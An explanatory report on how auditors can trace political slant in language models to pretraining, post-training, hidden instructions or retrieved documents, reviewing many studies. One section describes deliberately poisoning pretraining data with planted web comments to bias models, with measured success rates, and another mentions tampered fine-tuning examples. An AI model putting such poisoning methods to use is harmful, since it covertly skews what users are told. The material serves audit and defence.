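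A base model can score near zero by agreeing and disagreeing at random, because the study's score subtracts agreement with the left from agreement with the right. A near-zero score therefore doesn't show that post-training created the slant. The base models' estimates also had wide margins of uncertainty, and their positions depended on the phrasing. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when it said "please respond".

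A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's answers reflect the question only a fraction *a* of the time and otherwise fall evenly on both sides. Then

measured slant = *a* × slant of the meaningful answers.

If the base version of the news assistant's model answered the question only a quarter of the time, scoring -0.60 when it did and 0 when it didn't, its measured slant would be -0.15. If post-training only taught the model to answer every time, its measured slant would quadruple to -0.60, even though the slant of its answers hadn't changed.

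The auditor can estimate *a* by adding factual questions in the same format. If the base model gets 62.5% of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%, then *a* is about 0.125 / 0.50, or 0.25. This estimate is rough because factual questions may be easier for a model than political ones. But if a base model does badly on the factual questions, a neutral score on the political ones is weak evidence that it has no slant.

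A base model also needs more repeats because its answers vary more at random. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained models as predictors of human judgements and found that the post-trained models varied much less but had larger systematic errors.

### Seven models and 28 pairs of countries

Bladon and Bent's study is the strongest case for post-training as the source of a slant. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from three Western and four Chinese companies. They gave the models short scenarios about two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, B shoots it down, and the two disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries and averaged the results over both orders of the names. Their main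 results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed which country the model preferred.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 on favouring China, which was not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The researchers had put a cautious sentence only in the chat models' prompts, but the gap remained when they gave both versions the same prompt. Qwen's chat version also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, so the slant did not require facts about real countries.

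Six of the seven families shifted toward their maker's side, meaning toward China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of at least six matches in seven would be 8/128, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.125, which is too high to rule out coincidence by the usual standard. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032. One of the six matches is GLM, whose base version behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction data. Without GLM, the count is five of six, and p on the first test rises to 0.22.

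A model can also shift toward its maker's side without ending up on it. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen finished clearly in favour of China. Baichuan 2 and GLM finished near zero, and Yi finished at -0.72.

Even Qwen's +2.91 may overstate the effect on its ordinary answers. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84. The countries it named were almost evenly split, because it tended to pick whichever came second. An auditor who finds a large shift in probabilities should therefore check whether the written answers shift too.

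Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might have revealed an existing preference instead of creating one. They think the Qwen pair points to a new preference, since the test clearly works on that family. But the chat version's high score shows only that the test works on the chat version. Although the base version put 99.8% of its probability on the two answer letters, its choice between them might have depended little on the scenarios. Adding scenarios with an obvious aggressor would show whether the base version could identify who was at fault.

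### Left-leaning text at every stage

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, started from the data. They used two language models to label samples of documents from the training collections of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are the results from the study's 2026 revision:

| Collection | Stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
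|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | Post-training | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | Post-training | 4.46 |

The labels probably understate the left-leaning share, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents on a test set of news articles. Political text made up about 2.5% of post-training documents, compared with 5.4% in pretraining. The post-training data is more lopsided, but the fine-tuning collection is less than a thousandth of the size of Dolma 3, and these counts don't show which stage has the greater effect on the model's slant.

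Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in training data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They scored documents by whether each supported or opposed a policy, and scored models on 239 statements from European voting guides, with 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the stances of OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 and 0.91 with those in Dolmino 3. After fine-tuning, the correlation between the model's stances and those in its fine-tuning data was 0.96. The researchers conclude that the match between data and model is already present after pretraining.

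The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only eight issues. The 95% interval for the 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.96 could easily be due to chance. Only OLMo 3 had data from every stage, and the base model's stance was too weak to establish on two of the eight issues.

### Exchanging the instruction data

Comparing a base model with its chat version can't show what would have happened if the company had started from a different base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models, which it calls cross-tuning. The study fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on both Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a large collection of language tasks. It repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as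 the order of the training examples.

An invented example shows how to read such an exchange. Suppose an auditor gets these slant scores:

| | Instruction data 1 | Instruction data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | -0.60 | -0.50 |
| Base model B | -0.20 | -0.10 |

Changing the base model moves the score by 0.40, whichever data the auditor uses, and changing the data moves it by 0.10, so the base model matters more here. If changing the data had moved model A's score by 0.50 and left model B's unchanged, the auditor could not report a separate effect for either factor, because the effect of each would depend on the other.

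Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they checked whether a model allocated more of a budget after a question that mentioned 74%. They then tested whether models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. They scored each way of grouping the models, with scores near 0 for meaningless groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more, but even those groups overlapped a lot. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

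A result especially relevant to Bladon and Bent's argument comes from a test of whether believable conclusions distort a model's judgement of logical arguments. Both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and -0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning on their usual data, OLMo scored -0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers exchanged the data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, so the base models had influenced the direction of a bias that was barely measurable before fine-tuning. Anyone who compared only the base and fine-tuned versions would have attributed the bias to the instruction data.

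OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so "pretraining" in this experiment covers everything about the base model. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter fine-tuning like this might leave more of the base model's behaviour in place.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to study opinions and got nearly the opposite result. The researchers fully fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" For the smaller Llama model, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by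 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The models' stances changed early in training, toward the most common stance in each dataset. Among the relevant examples, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Supportive answers on every topic may partly reflect agreeableness rather than a political view, as Bhatia and colleagues note about synthetic data in general. Still, neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, and a company could shift its model's stance on immigration by choosing one over the other.

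### How much of the conflict remains

The main findings look like this side by side:

| Study | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | Preferences between countries | Weak in most base models, often strong after post-training |
| Faulborn and colleagues | Left-right stances | Near the centre in base models, left after instruction tuning |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on 11 topics | Followed the instruction data |
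| Ceron and colleagues | Stances on eight policy issues | Matched the data from the base stage onward |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 32 cognitive biases | Depended more on the base model than on instruction data |
| Yahia and colleagues | Social stereotypes | Appeared early in pretraining and then changed little |

Some of these results concern different biases, so they don't conflict. Yahia and colleagues found that the stereotype score of a small OLMo 2 model rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, as it was learning basic language skills. That makes sense if a stereotype is mainly a matter of which words occur together, which is what base models learn. But whether to take a side on immigration is a question about how to reply to someone, and instruction data consists of replies. It would be a mistake to use the stereotype results to decide where a political slant came from.

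Much of the disagreement between Ceron and colleagues and Faulborn and colleagues disappears if one separates the direction of a slant from its size. A correlation measures whether a model leans most on the same issues as its data, and in the same direction, but not how strongly it leans overall. Suppose a base model scores -0.04, -0.08 and +0.02 on three issues and its chat version scores -0.40, -0.80 and +0.20. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly with each other, so they correlate equally well with any training data, even though only the base model looks almost neutral. A base model could therefore be nearly neutral and still have a correlation of 0.91 with its training data.

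The correlations are also weak evidence about causes. The four pretraining collections had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3's stances would probably match Falcon's data, which it never trained on, almost as well as its own. The fine-tuning data leaned in the same direction as the pretraining data on every issue, so a base model might also match fine-tuning data it was never trained on. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and train again, as Bhatia and colleagues did for post-training and others have done by adding documents to pretraining.

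Experiments of this kind suggest that a small, lopsided set of opinions can have a large effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on survey questions, varying the share of answers that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, instead of another. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, 86% of the political documents lean left (a ratio of 6.28 to 1), and a model's answers could lean further left than that if the same amplification occurs. But Liu and colleagues' data were all opinion questions, while political documents are a small part of OLMo's, so the effect there may be much smaller.

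Itzhak and colleagues found that exchanging instruction data changed little, while Bhatia and colleagues found that it changed a lot. This disagreement remains unresolved because the studies differed in the types of bias they tested and the strength of the fine-tuning, and nobody has run both sets of tests on the same models. Exchanging instruction data would also be the best way to follow up the Qwen result. If Alibaba's instruction data made a Llama base model favour China just as strongly, the case for post-training as the cause would be much stronger.

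Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, suggest a further reason why studies might disagree. They gave OLMo 3 7B open-ended prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and called a prompt biased if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the answer survived:

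| Stage | Biased prompts | Bias survived rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| After DPO | 46.2% | not listed here |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% |

Post-training nearly tripled the number of biased prompts, but most of the added biases depended on the wording. A study would therefore attribute most of the bias to post-training if it used one wording per question, but to pretraining if it counted only biases that held across wordings. These results come from questions about preferences such as favourite butterflies, so they may not carry over to political opinions. But an auditor who already has several wordings of each question can easily check how much of the slant appears in all of them.

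Comparisons between training stages also need a separate score for each topic. In most of Haller and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning changed bias only a little. One exception was the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated the politicians' agreement with this statement by 21 percentage points, while the tuned version underestimated it by 26.5 points.

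### Finding the stage that changed the slant

Comparing checkpoints can show at which training stage a slant appeared, but not what in that stage caused it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options through the training of two versions of OLMo. In the Instruct version, the bias stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. In the Think version, which went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near the base model's level. DPO used comparisons of chat replies for the Instruct version and comparisons of reasoning quality for the Think version, so the jump probably came from the content of the preference data rather than the DPO method.

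Bhatia and colleagues' results on preference training fit this explanation. Preference training on two widely used datasets mostly left the stances from fine-tuning in place, although one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. When the researchers paired replies supporting a position with replies opposing it, DPO moved the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration by about 0.5 in whichever direction they rewarded.

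The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a strong preference for one party's views, then trained it further on an even mix. Another round of fine-tuning removed the preference, but DPO left most of it in place. If a model is slanted after DPO on balanced data, an auditor therefore has good reason to check an earlier stage.

Pretraining can also affect a model's slant through post-training. Reinforcement learning often uses a separate reward model to score replies, and developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep value biases from their base models. If a reward model inherits a preference for one side's arguments, the assistant's slant will grow during post-training even though the preference came from pretraining. Because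 the two stages interact in this way, it may be impossible to give each a percentage of the result.

The auditor should run both the base and post-trained versions in the same plain-text format, then run the post-trained version again in its normal chat format. Comparing the two plain-text runs shows what post-training changed, and comparing the two runs of the post-trained version shows how much the chat format adds. Some chat formats insert a default system message when the auditor supplies none, so the auditor should print the complete input before attributing any difference to training.

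### Hidden instructions in closed products

None of this works on a closed product whose developer hasn't released the base model. Outsiders see only the final answers, which reflect pretraining, post-training and any hidden instructions together.

When Bladon and Bent gave Qwen's chat version a short instruction to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its score on favouring China fell from +3.09 to +1.37. That drop of 1.72 is larger than the whole effect of post-training in most of the other model families they tested.

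Suppose an outsider measured a preference of +1.37 in a closed chatbot. Post-training might have produced that preference, with no instruction about countries. It might instead have produced a preference of +3.09 that a hidden instruction about neutrality partly suppressed. Or the trained model might be neutral, with a hidden instruction to treat China's position sympathetically. The outsider would see the same score in all three cases. Asking more questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

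Switching to the API doesn't reliably separate the effects of hidden instructions from those of training, because the API may have hidden instructions of its own and can differ from the chat product in other ways. Adding a neutral instruction doesn't reliably separate them either, because it may weaken the effect of a trained preference as well as that of a hidden instruction. A sudden change in the answers, like Grok's in July 2025, points to edited instructions more than to new pretraining. But a company can also replace a model with a newly fine-tuned one overnight, so timing alone can't distinguish edited instructions from new fine-tuning.

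The developer could find out whether hidden instructions contribute to the slant by running the same version of the model with and without them, on the same questions and with search off. If the slant disappeared without the instructions, post-training alone would not explain it. An outside auditor would need access to that test or a verifiable record of it. A published system prompt would be enough only if the auditor could confirm that it was complete and that the product was using it when the answers were collected. Without such evidence, an outsider can attribute the slant only to the model and its hidden instructions together.

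## Tracing slant to training documents

Comparing checkpoints can place a slant in one stage of training, but that stage may contain billions of documents. An auditor with access to the data can search it for slanted text, estimate how much particular documents influenced the model, or retrain the model without those documents. Finding slanted text gives the weakest evidence of what caused the slant. Retraining gives the strongest but costs the most.

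### From finding a document to removing it

If the developer of the news assistant found two million pages about minimum wages in the pretraining data, most of them favouring a rise, that would fit the assistant's closed-book score of -0.60 but wouldn't show that the pages produced it. The slant may have come from pages on other subjects or from example replies in post-training. Ceron and colleagues' counts of left- and right-leaning documents have the same limitation.

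A document's influence is the difference it makes to the trained model. If S is the slant score, then

influence of d = S(model trained on all the data) - S(model trained on all the data except d).

If the assistant scores -0.60 with the two million pages and would have scored -0.45 without them, their influence is -0.15. Here d is a group of documents, which is usually more useful than a single document because removing one page from billions changes almost nothing, and removing one copy of a reprinted article leaves the other copies in place.

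Calculating influence exactly requires retraining the model for every document or group of documents. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, reports that even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs.

Many methods therefore estimate influence from an already trained model. Training on a document shifts the model's parameters in a direction, called a gradient, that makes the document's text more likely. These methods calculate this direction for every document and for the slanted answer, and they give a document a high score if its direction is similar to the answer's.

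An auditor can check such an estimate by removing the high-scoring documents and training the model again. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes a check by the researchers Matlin and Chakraborty that takes less computation. They traced which documents had most influenced abilities such as social reasoning, then made OLMo 3 "unlearn" those documents. However, unlearning alters a finished model, so the result may differ from a model that was never trained on them.

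### When shared wording looks like influence

Jiao and colleagues compared gradient methods with BM25, an ordinary text search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. In an older test, a model completes a fact, such as the name of a sitcom that ran on NBC for eleven seasons, and each method must find the training sentences that support it. Text search has an advantage in this test because those sentences often closely resemble the question.

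The researchers therefore built a second test with altered facts. They consistently swapped some names in the training data. For example, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in a sentence about where an Italian cheese came from. A model trained on such sentences might then write that the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The cheese sentence helped cause that mistake but shares few words with it.

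These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with LESS as the gradient method:

| Test | Text search | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| True facts: supporting sentences found in the top 50 | 86.6% | 3.6% |
| True facts: answers still correct after removing the top 10 and retraining | 39.3% | 29.3% |
| Altered facts: responsible sentences found in the top 50 | 31.3% | 49.1% |
| Altered facts: altered answers that remained after removing the top 10 and retraining | 27.3% | 23.0% |

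Text search seemed far better on the true facts, but removing the sentences that LESS chose did more damage to the model's knowledge. LESS had therefore found more influential sentences, even though the benchmark listed few of them as support. An auditor who searched the training data for text resembling the job-loss answer could make the same mistake, because the search would return articles that agree with the answer whether or not the model learned its view from them.

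Gradient methods can also rank a document highly because it resembles the model's output, even if it had little influence on it. In another test, Jiao and colleagues used these methods to find a few harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones. When they added examples in which an assistant refused harmful requests, LESS's average score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.627 to 0.372 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Models trained to recognise harmful text lost hardly any accuracy. In a slant audit, an article that quotes an argument to rebut it might rank as highly as one that makes the argument.

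No method performed best on every task, and the fact-tracing tests used only a few thousand training examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would work on billions of pretraining documents.

### Six studies of state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) uses several kinds of evidence to trace a political slant to its origins. Five of the paper's six studies concern China.

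They began by looking for state text in CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an auditor who searched by publisher would have missed most of them.

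This shows that state text was available to developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train on. The second study therefore tested what their models remembered. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state texts, gave each of five models the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it completed the rest almost word for word. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had probably seen the wording in training, perhaps on sites that copied it. But this doesn't show that the phrases affected the models' opinions.

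Only the third study changed the training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English instruction training. In almost 80% of comparisons, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did. No difference between the models would give 50%.

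Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the effect therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind. If the only comparison had been with the original model, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the scripts. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on general web pages still called China an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democratic country.

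This is causal evidence for a small model. The effect may differ in a commercial model, partly because the state media came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and later documents probably have more influence than earlier ones.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which language they came from, and asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions. When a language model judged a larger set of answers about China, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

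This experiment shows that the language of the question affects the answer, but the link to state media is correlational. Ordinary Chinese web pages may also be more favourable to China than English ones, as the third study suggests, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. The fifth study found the same pattern in 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, so the gap wasn't caused by the way researchers wrote their questions.

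In the sixth study, the researchers looked for the pattern in 37 other countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live there, so that country's media probably supply much of the training text about its politics. Four commercial models answered 4,941 questions in both English and the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. Questions about the United States and China generally didn't show this pattern, which makes it less likely that the models are just more positive in certain languages. The result is still correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages.

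Retrieval probably played no part in these results. Waight and colleagues tested the commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025, using dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They mention no search tool in their methods, although they don't state that search was off. They also tried two example questions in the ChatGPT and Claude apps, where search might have been available.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This seems plausible, especially since the third study shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect. The missing evidence is a comparison between a commercial-scale model trained with the state text and the same model trained without it.

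### Can outsiders plant text in training data?

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found was probably unintentional. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether someone could deliberately influence a model by adding text to other people's web pages, such as in comment sections. They simulated this without posting anything on live sites. Their estimate combines the chances that a page accepts comments, that the added text survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's quality filters.

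They estimated that planted text could reach the final training set through about 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters they used.

Researchers measured this effect by training small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% without the planted text. When it made up 0.001%, the figure was still 63.7%. The smaller amount may be more realistic, because a comment is usually only a small part of a page.

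Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The largest model then preferred the favoured company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% without planted text. More of the effect remained in the smallest model, where the figures were 63.9% and 56.5%. A developer who tested only the finished assistant could miss an influence that was clear in the base model. It isn't known whether planted political claims would behave the same way, or what would happen in much larger models. The study shows that this route into training data is feasible, but it isn't evidence that the Kremlin-linked sites in search results have used it.

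### Predicting changes from preference data

Post-training sets are much smaller than pretraining collections, which makes tracing easier. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict, without running the training, how DPO would change the values of OLMo 3 7B. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a post about this work, they measured values with 43,960 questions that each implicitly require a model to choose between two of 265 values. They then ranked the values by how often the model chose each one.

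Sun and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected replies in each DPO pair and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. If the activity on the preferred replies pointed further toward playfulness, for example, they predicted that training would make the model more playful. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was entirely correct.

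However, most of the change came from OLMo refusing fewer requests after DPO, and Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting only that. In a political audit, a model that starts refusing fewer requests could appear to have changed its opinions.

A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the data caused each change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a more direct test that involves training separate models on 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values.

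### Slanted answers about economics

A model can also become slanted on subjects that its fine-tuning data never mentions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers favoured free markets, another leaned left, and a third was balanced. All were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. None mentioned parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

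Fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers moved the model right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and fine-tuning on the left-leaning answers moved it left. Comparing these two versions with each other or with the balanced one is more informative than comparing them with the original GPT-4.1, because fine-tuning on any economics answers might change a model. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3, and it persisted when the researchers mixed in generic training data.

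Some of the change may have been toward extreme answers in general. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised the model's extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to elicit hard-left views.

Even answers about music had an effect. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 conversational questions about music, with answers that preferred country to pop, indie and hip-hop, and it scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts. An auditor would find no political text in that dataset, and no articles about crime or the environment in the economics data. Comparing models trained with and without the data is the most reliable way to discover this kind of influence.

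### When one publisher enters twice

The same publisher can influence an answer through training and again through retrieval. This is probably common, because text that is free to read is easy for developers to collect and for search engines to index. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while some independent newspapers are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

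Suppose a financial newspaper writes mostly about the costs of minimum wages. Its developer partner trains two versions of a model, one with the newspaper's archive and one without, and an auditor tests each with the newspaper's articles or with balanced articles from elsewhere. These slant scores are invented:

| | Balanced articles retrieved | Newspaper's articles retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the newspaper | 0.00 | +0.30 |
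| Trained with the newspaper | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The model's slant score starts at +0.35. Replacing the retrieved articles lowers it by 0.20, and removing the newspaper's archive from training lowers it by 0.05. Doing both lowers it by 0.35, which is 0.10 more than the sum of the separate changes. Either the retrieved articles or the training archive can produce that 0.10 alone, so testing them one at a time understates the newspaper's influence.

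An auditor also can't assume that an article has the same effect in the prompt as in training. When Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, its answers moved in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but much less. The comparison isn't equal, since fine-tuning used the whole dataset and went through it four times.

### Separating the routes with new and invented subjects

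Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it about events after its training cutoff, as in the proposed test of older and newer false claims. If the model reports a detail only when an article is in the prompt, that detail came through retrieval.

Slant is harder to trace than facts, because a publisher may have used the same language long before the event it describes. Chinese state media, for example, have repeated some political phrases for years, so a model could use them to describe a new party congress without having read anything about it. Questions about new events can therefore help show whether a model's facts came from training or retrieval, but not whether its slant did.

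Invented subjects give the auditor more control. Suppose the auditor invents a town that raises its minimum wage, keeps live search off, and gets these average scores over many questions:

| What the model reads | Slant score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the town | -0.30 |
| A neutral report | -0.05 |
| A report stressing costs, with no publisher named | +0.25 |
| The same report under the financial newspaper's name | +0.40 |

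Training gave the model no facts about the town, so the -0.30 reflects its general slant on minimum wages, or its instructions. Replacing the neutral report with the one on costs moves the score by 0.30 through retrieval. Adding the newspaper's name moves it by another 0.15. Like other name effects, this shift comes from the model, which may have learned the association from the newspaper itself or from what others wrote about it.

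A developer can also reverse the test by putting invented facts only in the training data. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer 43.6% of the time after training on altered facts, compared with 1.9% without that training. To compare the two routes directly, the developer could write matching reports about two invented towns, then put one town's reports in the training data and the other's in the retrieval corpus. A second run with the towns swapped would check whether their names affect the result.

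Before relying on a cutoff date, the auditor should ask the model about the new events with search off, because post-training may include material newer than the pretraining data. If the answers include correct details that couldn't be guesses, the auditor needs newer events or invented ones.

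## Combining the tests into a finding

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise people who investigate AI failures to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The full prompt, including the instructions and retrieved documents, usually disappears after each request unless someone logs it. Document collections change as people add and delete pages, so the search results behind today's answer may be gone next month. Model weights and training data last longest, but outsiders can rarely get them.

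### The order of the tests

An audit of slant can start the same way, and then use each result to decide which test is worth running next:

1. Save the answers, queries, search results, documents and citations, along with the date, the settings and the model version.
2. Measure the slant in normal use.
3. Give the saved documents back to the model with live search off, and check that the slant is about the same.
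4. Replace the documents with a balanced set, then with irrelevant ones, then with none. Swap the content and the publishers' names.
5. If the documents matter, find out why the system retrieved them, and remove passages to explain particular answers.
6. If a slant remains with balanced documents, test the instructions, then compare training stages, then trace the training data.
7. Repeat the main comparison with another model, changing the model and the documents separately and together.

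The third step shows whether later results will apply to the real product. The training tests come late because they are slow and may be unnecessary. Llama 405B, for example, scored -0.81 on politics without documents, but by the earlier estimate it would score only about -0.04 with neutral ones. An auditor who started from the -0.81 score could spend months tracing a slant that users of a search product would hardly see.

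Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the scores of successive components. They asked 220 questions such as "Name a person known for working as a painter", each with one man and one woman as possible answers. Without documents, Llama 3 8B chose 118 men and 102 women, a score of -0.07 on a scale where -1 means all men. The retriever then supplied one biography per question, of a man in 198 cases and a woman in 22. With these biographies, Llama chose the same number of men and women as the retriever, a score of -0.80. Nearly all the slant therefore seems to have come from the documents.

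An auditor who compares components has to weight them in the same way. The questions covered 55 occupations equally, but the whole collection of biographies includes almost 19,000 politicians. Weighting the occupations equally puts the collection's score at about -0.55, so the search added about 0.25. Without that weighting, the collection scores -0.49 and the search seems to have added 0.31.

### What each level of access allows

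Researchers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what grey-box means. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean having a system's logs, instructions and document store but not the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean having some of the model's internals, such as its log probabilities. System logs would help an auditor trace a search, and log probabilities would help measure a passage's influence. A finding should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

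| Access | Tests it allows | Causes the auditor can tell apart | Causes that remain mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Varying the questions, turning search on and off where possible, scoring cited pages | The user's wording or stated identity from everything else | Training and hidden instructions; the search query, the ranking and the choice of pages |
| Programming access (API) | Supplying documents, swapping content and names, connecting a search tool that logs everything | The supplied documents from everything else; their text from their publishers' names | Pretraining, post-training and hidden instructions; the steps of the product's own search |
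| Downloadable weights | Controlling the whole prompt, reading probabilities, comparing the base and post-trained models if both are available | Instructions from training; pretraining from post-training | Particular training documents; the steps of the product's own search |
| Developer's data and logs | Examining real queries, results and instructions; comparing checkpoints; retraining | Each step of the search and each stage of training | Overlapping causes; documents whose influence would cost too much to measure |

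Having the weights doesn't help an auditor see how a live product searches. An operator that builds on another company's model has the search logs but not the weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its collection doesn't reproduce the behaviour when tested alone. The model's developer traces the behaviour to tampered fine-tuning examples. A regulator who sees only the answers can show that they are harmful, but not whether the model or its inputs caused the harm.

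### Rules that give auditors access

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) states that outside researchers and civil society groups typically have only black-box access, while third-party auditors have somewhat more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion. Some recent rules reduce this dependence, but only for certain people and purposes.

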